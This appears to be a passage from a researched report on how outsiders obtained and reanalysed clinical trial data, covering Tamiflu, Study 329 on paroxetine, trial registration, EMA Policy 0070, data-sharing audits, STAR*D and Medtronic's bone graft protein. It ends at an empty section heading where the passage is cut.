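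A rival analysis, *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (Dobson, Whitley and colleagues, 2015), used individual patient records from nine Roche trials with 4,328 adults. Roche supplied the data and paid for the work through an unrestricted grant to a foundation. Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM, 2015) reproduces the paper's statement that neither Roche nor the foundation had any role in the analysis or the decision to publish.

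| Result in adults treated for flu | Cochrane team | Dobson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time with symptoms, all patients | 16.8 hours shorter | 17.8 hours shorter |
| Time with symptoms, confirmed flu only | – | 25.2 hours shorter |
| Hospital admissions | No significant difference, all patients | 0.6% on the drug, 1.7% on placebo, confirmed flu only |
| Chest complications | Unverified pneumonia down 1 percentage point, all patients | Complications needing antibiotics 4.9% on the drug, 8.7% on placebo, confirmed flu only |
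| Nausea | Up 3.7 percentage points | Up 3.7 percentage points |
| Vomiting | Up 4.6 percentage points | Up 4.7 percentage points |

The two teams got almost the same answer when they asked the same question about the same kind of patient. Both found that Tamiflu shortens symptoms by less than a day on average across everyone treated, and makes some people sick. The Cochrane team also found more psychiatric problems among people taking it to prevent flu, about one extra case for every 94 people, though the estimate was very uncertain. Dobson and colleagues found no psychiatric effect, but they analysed only treatment trials.

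The argument over hospital admissions is largely about which patients to count. The Cochrane team included everyone who entered the trials with suspected flu, which is closer to the situation of a doctor who prescribes before test results arrive. Dobson and colleagues concentrated on patients with laboratory-confirmed flu, since an antiviral drug can hardly help someone who has a different illness. About two thirds of the patients had confirmed flu, according to the NHS's summary of *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*. If the drug cut admissions by 1.1 percentage points in that group and did nothing for the others, the reduction across all patients would be about 0.7 points. The Cochrane team's margin of error included a reduction of that size, so the two results do not contradict each other.

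Counting only infected patients could make the two groups less comparable than random assignment had made them, because Tamiflu may have affected who counted as infected. The trials used a rise in antibodies as one sign of infection, and the full Cochrane review found that this rise was less common among patients on Tamiflu. Any such effect was probably small, since 66% of the drug group and 68% of the placebo group counted as infected. However, *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* points out that Dobson and colleagues found no benefit in patients without confirmed flu. That is the expected result for a drug that acts on the virus, and it counts against the Cochrane team's view that the effect on symptoms was non-specific.

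The evidence on pneumonia is poor whichever patients are counted. In the Cochrane analysis, the reduction came from cases that patients reported without confirmation by X-ray or laboratory test. It was not significant in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. In *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, the full Cochrane review of Tamiflu and a similar drug, Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) concluded that the trials could not settle whether the drugs reduce complications, because none of the trials had defined complications. *The Value of Neuraminidase Inhibitors for the Prevention and Treatment* adds that the trials focused on healthy adults and were not designed to detect effects on serious complications. Full access showed that the trials had never properly measured what governments most wanted to know, and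 reanalysis could not supply the missing diagnoses.

Members of the Cochrane team were among those who wrote to the Lancet to criticise the 2015 paper, and Dobson and colleagues replied. Tamiflu remained in use after the dispute, and *A comparison of national seasonal influenza treatment guidelines across the Asia Pacific*, from 2025, still describes it as the first-line treatment for flu. The study reports are now much easier to get. The BMJ hosts them in an open database. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, a 2023 review, took the unpublished trials from there, so its researchers did not have to repeat the Cochrane team's correspondence with Roche.

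### Registering trials before they start

Trial registration makes something like the FDA's list public. Before enrolling patients, the sponsor enters the trial and its main outcome in an open register, so outsiders know the trial exists whatever its result. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that had not been registered in advance. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials. It also required sponsors to post summary results within 12 months of completion or face fines of up to $10,000 a day (Mitra-Majumdar and Kesselheim, 2022, *Reporting bias in clinical trials*).

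Reporting has improved since then. A 2022 update of *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, repeated the FDA comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had again judged half the trials positive, 15 out of 30. Journals openly reported 47% of the other 15 as failures, up from a slightly revised 11% for the older drugs. The inflation of effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05 and disappeared when the team counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. For the two newest drugs, the articles agreed with the FDA on every trial.

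The team's list of 30 trials suggests that registration helped. All 22 trials with a number in a public register were published in a journal, while six of the eight without one remain unpublished. This is not proof, because the registered trials also tend to be more recent, and Turner and colleagues note that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have brought much of the improvement anyway. Registration also did not prevent every distortion. Two registered trials that had each failed were published only in a joint article, which used a different method for handling dropouts and reported a positive result.

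Mitra-Majumdar and Kesselheim cite a study that found similar progress for heart and diabetes drugs, though with gaps. It covered 183 trials behind drugs approved between 2005 and 2014. Sponsors registered 83% of the trials and published 92% in journals, but posted results in the public register for only 54%. Of the published trials, 97% of those conducted after the 2007 law agreed with the FDA's conclusions, compared with 84% of earlier ones.

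By late 2021 the US government could have demanded more than $5 billion in fines for missing results, but the agencies responsible had rarely taken any action. Journals have been lax as well. A project called COMPare checked 67 trials that five leading journals published in late 2015 and early 2016, and found that only nine articles reported the same outcomes as the protocol and the register. When the project told the journals, only the BMJ and the Lancet agreed to publish corrections. A register lets outsiders catch a sponsor that has switched outcomes, but someone has to compare it with the article, and the journal has to be willing to publish what they find.

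### GlaxoSmithKline's register

In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of concealing unfavourable results on the use of its antidepressant paroxetine in young people, including those of the trial Study 329. *Perspectives on the Efficacy of Antidepressants for Child and Adolescent Depression* (Raz, 2005) describes an analysis that added six unpublished trials in young people, obtained with the help of the British regulator, to the published evidence. With these included, only fluoxetine still had robust evidence that it worked, although a later review with more data was more favourable to the other drugs.

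To settle the case, GlaxoSmithKline agreed to post the results of all its drug trials online. The register includes trials that a company runs after a drug's approval, which are missing from the FDA's files on the original application. Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014) downloaded 371 summaries of paroxetine studies for *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* and found 39 usable placebo-controlled trials. Eleven of the 27 depression trials dated from after approval, and no earlier pooled analysis had included them. In the 12 anxiety trials, the effect size was 0.32 for published trials and 0.17 for unpublished ones, so the published evidence was again too favourable.

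Sugarman and colleagues could also check part of the register against FDA data. The register listed fewer patients for 11 of the 16 trials that appeared in both, by 1 to 12 in each group. These differences had almost no effect on the results, but nobody would have noticed them without a second source. The later trials had no such source, so the researchers relied on the company having met the terms of the settlement. The register contains only summaries, and the settlement bound only one company.

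### The European Medicines Agency's Policy 0070

The EMA went further than either registration or GlaxoSmithKline's settlement by deciding to publish the study reports themselves. It announced this plan in November 2010, while the Cochrane team was still asking Roche for the Tamiflu reports. The agency adopted it as Policy 0070 in 2014, applied the policy to drug applications submitted from January 2015, and published the first reports in October 2016. Companies may propose redactions of confidential commercial information, but the agency decides whether to accept each one. Outsiders can read the published reports without asking the sponsor or explaining why they want them.

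The agency could publish the reports only if it had the staff to process them. In December 2018 it suspended the policy as it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It made an exception for Covid-19 medicines during the pandemic, but for most other new drugs the suspension lasted until September 2023. The agency then restarted publication in stages, beginning with medicines that contain a new active substance.

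The policy does not cover older drugs like Tamiflu, whose makers applied for approval long before 2015. Researchers have to request the reports on those drugs one by one, as the Cochrane team did. The policy also does not cover individual participant data, so anyone who wants to reanalyse a trial patient by patient must still ask the sponsor or apply through one of the request platforms that several companies have joined.

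## Study 329, and how often reanalysis changes a trial's conclusion

Study 329, a trial of paroxetine in adolescents, figured in New York's lawsuit against GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). Outsiders later rechecked the trial using individual participant data, and their paper, *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015), concluded that the drug had been neither effective nor safe. Unlike the missing antidepressant trials, Study 329 had been published in a prominent journal. The dispute was about whether the article described the results correctly, and some of it depended on what doctors had written in the patients' original records.

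### The 2001 paper

SmithKline Beecham, which became GSK in 2000, paid for the trial. Between 1994 and 1997, 12 psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 patients aged 12 to 18 with major depression. For eight weeks, 93 of them took paroxetine (sold as Paxil), 95 took the older antidepressant imipramine, and 87 took a placebo.

The protocol named two main outcomes, both based on the Hamilton scale, a depression score from 0 to 52 on which higher is worse. They were the average fall in score and the share of patients who "responded", meaning their score at least halved or ended at 8 or below.

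In 2001 the psychiatrist Martin Keller and 21 co-authors published the results of Study 329 in the Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry. They described paroxetine as "generally well tolerated and effective" for adolescents, but the drug had not significantly outperformed placebo on either main outcome. The article's only significant results were for four measures that the protocol did not include.

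The BMJ (2015) notes that an outside medical writer hired by the company, not any of the 22 authors, wrote the article's original manuscript. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, the writer worked from a summary of the company's report on the trial. The company then sent the article to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine off-label (for a use that regulators had not approved).

In 2002 an FDA reviewer judged that Study 329 "should be considered as a failed trial" (Doshi, 2015, *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment*). That same year, New York's attorney general calculated, American doctors wrote more than two million prescriptions for the drug for children and adolescents, after a marketing campaign that praised its "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety". Nobody can say how many of those prescriptions the article reporting the trial caused.

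In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*. The charges included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents and helping to prepare and distribute a misleading journal article. The article stayed in the journal unchanged.

### How the outsiders got the records

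In 2013 Peter Doshi, one of the Tamiflu reviewers, and several colleagues started the Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials (RIAT) initiative. They ask sponsors to publish missing trials and correct misleading articles. If a sponsor declines, an outside team publishes its own account of the trial, following the original protocol so that it cannot choose methods to suit its argument. GSK did not offer to correct the Study 329 article and maintained that it reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors.

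Le Noury and six colleagues took on the trial. GSK made three sets of records available to them, on different terms.

| Records | What they contain | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study report | Results, and lists of each patient's side effects in the doctors' words | Free to anyone on GSK's website |
| Individual participant data | Each patient's scores, ready for statistical analysis | Remote access for researchers GSK approved |
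| Case report forms | About 77,000 pages that doctors filled in during the trial | Remote access, after negotiation |

GSK also had to approve the team's analysis plan, which took about five weeks. The case report forms were the hardest to use. The team could view them only through a remote desktop, which was so slow that in effect one person had to do all the reading. That person read the forms of 93 of the 275 patients (34%). These were the 85 patients listed as withdrawn from the trial and eight others the team knew had become suicidal. At least 1,000 pages were missing from these forms, with no clear pattern.

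Le Noury and colleagues were independent of GSK and had no outside funding, but they were not neutral. They disclosed that David Healy had testified against GSK in lawsuits over paroxetine, and that a law firm had paid Jon Jureidini to analyse documents for a class action over Study 329. They classified the side effects without knowing which drug each patient had taken, to guard against bias. They also published their code, detailed tables and a log of their sources so others could check their work.

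### Whether paroxetine worked

| Result after eight weeks | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in Hamilton score | 10.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 0.20 |
| Patients who responded | 66.7% | 58.5% | 55.2% | 0.27 |

These figures match the company's internal report, and Le Noury and colleagues found no discrepancy between their efficacy analyses and the company's. The two sides disagree about which outcomes should count.

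Paroxetine's advantage over placebo was 1.6 points, well short of the 4 points that the protocol set as clinically meaningful. Based on the published standard errors, the true difference probably lies between −0.7 and 3.9 points. The trial is therefore good evidence against a benefit of 4 points, but it cannot rule out a smaller one, so the reanalysis's description of paroxetine as "ineffective" is slightly too strong.

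The choice of patients and statistical test also affects the result. Among patients who stayed for all eight weeks, 81% responded to paroxetine and 65% to placebo. A simple comparison of these two groups gives a p-value of about 0.045, just below the usual threshold. But the protocol gave priority to an analysis that included dropouts, using their last recorded score, and there the same comparison gives about 0.12. The protocol also required a significant difference across all three groups before any pairwise comparisons. SmithKline Beecham's report and the 2001 article presented only pairwise comparisons.

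The main argument is about the four extra measures. *Study 329* (Healy, 2015) reproduces a letter in which nine of the original authors answered the reanalysis. They write that the academics, not the sponsor, added the measures before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug, because specialists had come to think the Hamilton scale suited young people poorly. If so, the additions were much less suspicious than measures chosen after seeing the results.

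The company's report also attributes the measures to an analysis plan dated about two months before the unblinding. But the report does not include that plan, and GSK never produced it despite repeated requests. The company had formally amended the protocol for other changes but not for this one.

Without the plan, outsiders cannot tell how many measures the researchers considered. In its report, SmithKline Beecham compared each of the two drugs with placebo on 28 outcomes in two versions of the data, for a total of 112 tests. If neither drug had an effect, five or six of those tests would on average reach significance by chance, with about half favouring the drug over placebo. A few significant results among so many tests are weak evidence that paroxetine works, regardless of who chose the measures.

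### How suicidal events became "emotional lability"

The 2001 article and the reanalysis differ much more on harms. During the trial, doctors wrote each side effect on the patient's case report form. Company staff copied these notes into a list, matched each one to a standard term in a coding dictionary, and counted the terms. The dictionary serves the same purpose as a classifier that sorts chatbot conversations. In both cases, anyone who receives only the categories cannot tell whether the sorting was right.

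SmithKline Beecham's dictionary put suicidal thoughts and acts under "emotional lability", a phrase that suggests mood swings. The 2001 article then grouped these events with headaches and dizziness as "nervous system" effects. It counted 115 such effects on paroxetine, less than twice the 65 on placebo. But headaches and dizziness made up 54 of the 115 and 50 of the 65. Without them, there were 61 effects on paroxetine, about four times the 15 on placebo.

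Le Noury and colleagues matched the doctors' original words to terms in MedDRA, the dictionary the FDA now uses. They also counted events that occurred while patients were coming off the drug.

| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour | Paroxetine (93) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's internal report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

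The team could do much of this recoding from the lists in the public report, but needed the case report forms because the staff had not copied everything to them. For the 31 paroxetine patients whose forms the team read, the forms contained 159 side effects and the lists only 136. Twelve of the 23 missing effects were psychiatric.

The team also used the forms to check why patients had left the trial. For the main eight weeks and the tapering period, the company's report listed no paroxetine patients who withdrew because of suicidality and one who withdrew because of an overdose. After recoding, the team counted five for suicidality, plus the overdose. Doctors had also recorded six placebo patients as stopping because the treatment did not work, although their Hamilton scores counted as a response. These errors again made paroxetine look better by comparison.

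The team could not say how many events the other 182 patients' forms would have added. It had picked the forms most likely to reveal problems, so the rate of omissions in them is a poor guide to the rest. It also read more forms from the paroxetine group than from the placebo group, which gave it more chances to find missed events among patients on the drug. But it also found more missed events per patient on paroxetine (23 among 31 patients) than on placebo (10 among 22).

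Le Noury and colleagues chose not to run significance tests on harms. By Fisher's exact test, a standard choice, if paroxetine made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as unusual as the original 5 against 1 about 21% of the time, and one at least as unusual as the recount's 11 against 2 about 2% of the time. The second result is fragile, because reclassifying two of the 11 paroxetine patients would raise the figure to about 6%. The team acknowledged that other researchers might code some cases differently and named three patients whose coding was especially open to question.

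Outsiders could have detected most of the other problems with less data. In *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, Zarin and Tse (2016) argue that advance registration would have exposed the changed outcomes, and that a public table of results would have shown the main findings without the favourable interpretation. They argue that only the miscoded side effects required detailed patient records to detect. They warn that prominent data-sharing proposals would release only the coded data, in which a suicide attempt would still have appeared as "emotional lability".

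### The original authors' reply

Keller and his eight co-signatories defend their choice of measures and object that MedDRA did not exist when they ran the trial. That is a fair defence of the label "emotional lability", but it does not explain why the article reported five suicidal patients on paroxetine when the company's report had seven, or why staff had left side effects off the lists.

They also object that the reanalysts demanded statistical proof of benefit but not of harm. Healy answers that trials are designed to measure benefits and are usually too small to prove harms, so a non-significant result should not reassure anyone. Healy is right, but reporting the counts with a margin of error would have shown how uncertain they were without dismissing them.

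The nine authors deny that anyone ghostwrote the article and say it was mainly the academics' work, with help from the company. Psychiatric News (2015) quotes them as saying that calling their trial misreported is "pejorative and wrong". Healy points out that GSK described the study as negative when it submitted the results to the FDA in 2002.

The original authors doubt that any reanalysis could definitively claim to have got the answer right. Healy accepts this and adds that this is why others need access to the data.

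### Finding an error and correcting the record

Reanalysts can publish a different account of a trial, but only the journal can retract or correct the original article. Jureidini and others had asked the journal for years to retract the 2001 article. By late 2025, other papers had cited it 451 times, some approvingly.

On September 8, 2025, the lawyer George Murgatroyd sued the journal's owner, the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, and its publisher, Elsevier. Murgatroyd had represented families whose children died by suicide after taking Paxil. He argued that selling access to a fraudulent article broke the District of Columbia's consumer protection law. On September 30 the journal attached its first notice to the article, an expression of concern, which warns readers of possible problems while a review continues. Both Murgatroyd and Jureidini think the lawsuit prompted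 it, but the academy would not comment on the timing.

The notice does not specify the concerns. Doshi told Retraction Watch that the journal had also not revealed who was carrying out the review, what it covered or whether the findings would be public.

A judge later dismissed the lawsuit, as Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* reported in April 2026. By then, more than ten years after the reanalysis, the journal had not finished its review and had neither corrected nor retracted the article, which still carried the expression of concern. In *Study 329 lawsuit collapses*, the journalist Maryanne Demasi wrote that the journal had "gone silent".

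A regulator's findings sometimes have more effect. The Jerusalem Post's *FDA findings lead to medical journal paper retraction* reports that a journal withdrew an article on a trial of Tavneos, a drug sold by Amgen, after the FDA's findings. But the FDA reviewer's 2002 verdict on Study 329 did not lead to a retraction.

### What published reanalyses found

Study 329 became famous because so much was wrong with it, which makes it a poor guide to how often outsiders would overturn a trial's conclusion. *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data* (Ebrahim, Sohani and colleagues, 2014) searched the medical literature up to March 2014 for reanalyses that used individual patient data to address the same question as the original trial. It found only 37, five of them by entirely independent researchers.

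Thirteen of the 37 reanalyses (35%) led to a different conclusion about whom to treat. Nine supported treating more patients, one fewer, and three different patients. Most of the changes were therefore in the opposite direction to Study 329, where the reanalysis gave doctors a reason to prescribe less.

The 35% is not an error rate for trials in general, because researchers do not choose trials to reanalyse at random. They may pick one because they already doubt its result, or because they hope to find that the treatment helps more people. Journal editors are also more interested in a reanalysis that changes the conclusion than in one that confirms it, so some confirmations probably went unpublished.

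A reanalysis can reach a different conclusion without the original being wrong. Eighteen of the reanalyses used different statistical methods and 12 defined or measured the outcome differently, and reasonable researchers can disagree about such choices.

### What happened when auditors asked for the data

A better way to estimate an error rate is to choose trials without regard to their results, request the data and redo the main analysis. Several research teams have tried this, but most of their requests failed.

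Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018), in *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*, requested data from 37 trials in The BMJ and PLOS Medicine, which had both made data sharing a condition of publication. Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022), in *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, randomly sampled 62 of the 292 main trials behind drugs approved in Europe between 2017 and 2019. Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues (2022), in *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, contacted the researchers behind 130 surgical trials.

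| Audit | Trials requested | Usable data received | Same conclusion on reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naudet and colleagues | 37 | 17 (46%) | 16, of which 14 fully reproduced |
| Siebert and colleagues | 62 | 10 (16%) | 10 |
| Bergeat and colleagues | 130 | 4 (3%) | 4 |

Naudet and colleagues could not classify one trial because the article did not explain the method clearly enough to repeat it. They found small errors or discrepancies in two others, including a mistake in the statistical code, but neither changed the conclusion. No reanalysis in any of the three audits contradicted the original trial.

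Data-sharing policies made less difference than their wording suggests. Bergeat and colleagues compared 65 trials published before a 2018 policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors with 65 published after it, and received data for two in each group. The policy required only a statement about sharing, and 11 of the later articles had one. Five of those promised data on request, but none of the five teams answered the request. Siebert and colleagues received no data for 52 trials, 40 of which belonged to companies with a data-sharing policy.

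Siebert and colleagues also waited a median of 253 days for the ten datasets they received. Pfizer turned down one request for lack of scientific merit, although a journal had already peer-reviewed and accepted the study's protocol. The sponsor of two diabetes trials explained that its steps to protect patients' identities made it impossible to reproduce the exact figures, even with the original code.

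### What the refusals can and cannot tell

Siebert and colleagues report that 10 of 62 trials, or 16%, "were reproduced". They counted a trial as not reproducible if they could not get its data, and they acknowledge that the missing results might hold up. The share of the 62 trials whose conclusions would survive could therefore be anywhere from 16% to 100%, by the same logic as the worst-case range for selective release.

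Even a random sample of ten trials would leave considerable doubt about how often reanalysis changes a conclusion. If reanalysis would change the conclusions of a quarter of all trials, there would still be about a 6% chance that it changed none in a random sample of ten. These ten were also not a random sample, because the sponsors decided which data to hand over.

The withheld trials may be worse. Naudet and colleagues point out that researchers who are confident in their results may share more readily. Siebert and colleagues cite a survey in which 97% of trial researchers were willing to share data for a pooled analysis of several trials, but only 73% for a reanalysis of their own trial. In the antidepressant files, most of the trials that sponsors left unpublished were ones the FDA had judged negative or questionable.

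But deciding not to publish a result is different from not answering a stranger's email about a published one. In the audit by Naudet and colleagues, nine research teams never replied or stopped replying, and another asked for £607 to prepare the data for its two trials. Some of those who refused cited sick leave or an embargo. In the European audit, the most common reason, given for 13 of the 52 trials, was that a follow-up study was still running. Researchers can give these reasons sincerely or to hide something, so a refusal by itself is very weak evidence that a result is wrong.

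AI companies give privacy as a main reason for withholding conversations, but nobody in the audit by Naudet and colleagues cited it, and sponsors raised it for only one of the 52 trials in the European audit.

The reassuring results for the shared trials are also limited in scope. All three audits rechecked the main outcomes but not the side effects, and they usually started from data that the original researchers had already cleaned and coded. Study 329 would probably have passed the check that Naudet and colleagues used, because the company had calculated the main outcomes correctly. Its problems were in the extra measures, the coding of harms and the article's conclusion.

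A trial can also be reproducible and still be weak. Bergeat and colleagues reproduced one surgical trial that had results for only 88 of its 203 patients. The original researchers had analysed just those 88, so they did the same and got matching numbers. Siebert and colleagues used a stricter test, working from each trial's protocol without looking at the published results, and they also checked how the articles presented the findings. One article, on the antidepressant esketamine, promoted a favourable result for a lower dose even though the protocol ruled out testing that dose once the higher one had failed.

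### STAR\*D, a trial with public money

Academic researchers can depart from a protocol even when no drug company is involved. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) funded STAR\*D, which enrolled 4,041 people with depression and gave them up to four treatments in turn until one worked. Doctors have relied on it heavily when deciding what to try after a first antidepressant fails.

*Restoring STAR\*D* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2025), conducted under the RIAT initiative, reanalysed the part of the trial in which 565 patients who had not recovered on the antidepressant citalopram, or appeared not to have, added either bupropion or buspirone. The protocol defined recovery, or "remission", as a Hamilton score below 8, given by assessors who did not know the patient's treatment. Patients also filled in a questionnaire at the clinic, but the protocol excluded it as a measure of results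 because doctors used the answers to adjust the treatment.

| Patients in remission | Bupropion | Buspirone |
|---|---|---|
| Original investigators, clinic questionnaire | 39.0% | 32.9% |
| Original investigators, Hamilton scale | 29.7% | 30.1% |
| Reanalysis, Hamilton scale | 25.0% | 25.8% |

The original investigators published both sets of figures but used the higher ones in their later summaries of the trial. The reanalysis figure for bupropion is 14 percentage points below the questionnaire figure. About nine of those points come from the change of measure and about five from the choice of patients.

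Xu and colleagues excluded 124 patients whom the original investigators had counted. Of these, 54 had a Hamilton score below 8 before they started the second drug, and the investigators' own rules excluded such patients. Counting their recovery as a success for the added drug makes the drug look better than it was. For the other 70, the score at the start of the trial was missing or too low to qualify.

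The STAR\*D investigators had rejected an earlier reanalysis by the same group, which found lower remission rates across the whole trial. In a 2023 reply in the American Journal of Psychiatry, they objected that the group had devised its rules for excluding patients after the fact and had dropped many who improved a great deal. That objection has some force for patients with missing scores, who may well have been depressed, but it is much weaker for the 54 who had recovered before the treatment began.

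The reanalysis has its own statistical flaw. Xu and colleagues test whether its remission rates differ from the published ones as if the two came from separate groups of people, but most of the patients are the same. Their finding that one difference is statistically significant therefore means little. The size of the difference is more informative and does not depend on that test.

Xu and colleagues found, as the original investigators had, that neither drug produced more remissions than the other. They also counted patients who developed suicidal thoughts during treatment, which the investigators had not reported for this part of the trial. The rate was 13.9% on buspirone and 3.6% on bupropion. Xu and colleagues had not expected this difference and know of no explanation for it, so it needs confirmation in other data before doctors rely on it.

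Xu and colleagues downloaded the patient records from NIMH and published their code, so another team can put any of the 124 patients back and see how the results change. They can do this without reading case report forms on a company's remote desktop.

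## Medtronic's bone graft data and access through an intermediary

GSK approved the Study 329 team's analysis plan and decided how the team could view the records. An intermediary is a separate body that decides, in place of the data holder, who may use the data and on what terms. In 2011 the device maker Medtronic agreed to give Yale University its trial data on a protein used in spinal surgery, and Yale commissioned two teams to analyse the data separately. Both teams worked from the same records, so the differences between their results show how much a reanalysis depends on who does it.

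### Thirteen trials without a complication

Surgeons treat some back problems by fusing vertebrae, usually with bone taken from the patient's hip. Medtronic's Infuse replaces that bone with rhBMP-2, a manufactured version of a human protein that makes bone grow. Aspenberg (2011), in *Under-reported complications related to BMP use in spine surgery*, notes that 13 company-funded trials with 780 patients reported no complications caused by the protein. But FDA databases and studies without company funding described bone loss near the implant and swelling that blocked patients' airways. *A Narrative Review on Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein 2* reports that in July 2008 the FDA warned of life-threatening complications when surgeons used the product in the neck, a use it had not approved.

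A count of zero among 780 patients is hard to believe. If 1% of them had suffered a complication from the protein, the trials should have recorded about eight, and the chance of recording none would have been about 1 in 2,500. But someone had to judge whether the protein had caused each complication, so the trials could have recorded many and still attributed none to it.

In *A critical review of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein* (2011), the Stanford surgeon Eugene Carragee and colleagues estimated that the risk of adverse events was 10 to 50 times what the company-funded papers had reported. The estimate compares the true risk with the published risk, so it does not mean that patients who received rhBMP-2 fared 10 to 50 times worse than patients who received hip bone. Carragee also edited The Spine Journal, which published the review (Richter, 2011, *Common spinal fusion product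 shown to be harmful in bold review*). In 2012 a US Senate committee found that Medtronic had worked with physician authors to edit, and sometimes write, parts of the published studies, according to Healio (2013).

### How Yale arranged the reviews

Medtronic joined the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project in August 2011. *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) describes what followed. Yale invited applications and chose teams from the University of York in Britain and Oregon Health & Science University. It gave both teams the same research aims and funding. In December 2011 it sent them patient-level data from 17 trials with 2,091 participants, along with protocols and internal reports. The teams also received 1,229 reports of adverse events that the FDA had collected between July 2003 and July 2012. The teams did not discuss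 their methods with each other, and they sent any questions for Medtronic through a Yale coordinator.

Medtronic paid for the work, according to Healio, but Low and colleagues write that the funders had no financial interest in the product. They may have considered Yale the funder because it commissioned the teams, though the description is misleading if the money came from Medtronic.

Medtronic could also comment on the drafts, which one of its representatives reviewed in 2012 alongside experts chosen by Yale. Low and colleagues mention no right to block publication, though they do not set out the contracts. The University of York's *A bone to pick* (2013) says the York researchers were solely responsible for the analysis and reporting. Both teams published in the Annals of Internal Medicine in June 2013, and Yale posted their full reports on its website.

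The teams registered their protocols publicly in February 2012, two months after the data arrived, but the registered versions did not include their detailed methods of analysis. Only Yale received the full protocols. This weakened registration as a safeguard, because an outsider cannot use the register to check whether a team chose its methods after seeing the results.

### What York and Oregon found

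The University of York compared the trial records with the published papers. Its *Adverse events under-reported* (2013) reports that only about 18.5% of the adverse events in the trial data had appeared in the published literature. For trials of Infuse, the licensed version of the product, the figure was 10.5%. Several papers had reported only "serious", "related" or "unanticipated" events without defining those terms, though journals rarely have room for every minor event. The Infuse trial data contained nearly ten times as many events as the published literature, close to the bottom of Carragee's range, although Carragee's team had measured something slightly different.

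Most of these events were not evidence against rhBMP-2 in particular, because Oregon found that the overall risk of an adverse event was about the same with rhBMP-2 as with hip bone. The papers had hidden how often patients had problems after either treatment, so nobody could assess the product's safety from the literature.

The teams' main results appear below. They come from Low and colleagues, except for York's fusion figure, which comes from the Congress of Neurological Surgeons' *rhBMP-2 increases fusion rates*. The ranges in parentheses probably contain the true values.

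| rhBMP-2 compared with the control treatment | York | Oregon, surgery from the front | Oregon, surgery from the back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of successful fusion | +12% (+2% to +23%) | +5% (−12% to +24%) | +16% (−4% to +41%) |
| Physical health score, out of 100 | +1.9 (+0.6 to +3.2) | +3.7 (+0.9 to +6.5) | +1.1 (−0.6 to +2.9) |

| Risk of cancer with rhBMP-2, as a multiple of the control group's | York | Oregon |
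|---|---|---|
| At 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
| At up to 48 months | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |

York concluded that rhBMP-2 makes fusion more likely, and Oregon concluded that it does not do so consistently. They reached different conclusions because they grouped the trials differently. York combined all the trials because it had found no sign that the effect depended on the type of operation. Oregon analysed each type separately because the operations differ in their risks and surgeons think about them separately. Smaller groups give wider margins of error, so an effect that is significant in the combined data can fail to be significant in the separate groups.

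Oregon's own figures support this explanation. Combining its two fusion estimates, weighted by precision, gives an increase of about 10% (range −3% to 25%). York's result is almost the same, except that its range happens to exclude zero. For the physical health score, the same calculation gives 1.8 points, compared with York's 1.9. York had also obtained patient data from one trial that Medtronic had not funded, which Oregon knew about but did not request.

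The teams' cancer findings differ because only Oregon reported a result at 24 months, when it found a significant increase. At 48 months their estimates were similar, and neither was significant. Cancer was rare in the trials and the cases were of many types, so a few more or fewer would have changed the 24-month figure considerably. The 48-month results don't rule out Oregon's 24-month estimate of 3.45, which falls within both teams' ranges.

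The teams also judged the published papers differently. York thought the missing data had made little difference to estimates of how well the product worked and had distorted only the evidence on side effects. Oregon concluded that early papers had misrepresented both benefits and complications through "selective reporting, duplicate publication and underreporting", as quoted by Healio.

### Why one reanalysis is not enough

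A hospital that had commissioned only York would have learned that rhBMP-2 helps bones fuse but barely reduces pain. If it had commissioned only Oregon, it would have learned that the product had no proven advantage and that patients who received it had more than three times the cancer risk after two years. Neither team made a mistake that would explain the difference. With only one report, the hospital could not have known which conclusions depended on the team's choices.

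Together, the two teams' analyses showed that the practical conclusion was fairly secure. Neither team found a benefit large enough to matter much to most patients, and neither could rule out a small increase in cancer. York's director, Lesley Stewart, was reassured that the two teams had reached the same broad conclusions. Stewart and a member of the Oregon team later wrote the comparison by Low and colleagues with Yale researchers, and they still disagreed about how to interpret the results.

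The test probably understates how much reanalyses can vary. Yale gave both teams the same aims and nearly all the relevant data, and both specialised in this kind of review. Teams that had to define their own question might differ more. Even perfect agreement would not have shown that the data were right, because the weaknesses of Medtronic's trials affected both analyses. Oregon thought the trials had recorded side effects poorly, and, as with the Tamiflu trials, reanalysis could not supply the missing data.

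### Three platforms for requesting trial data

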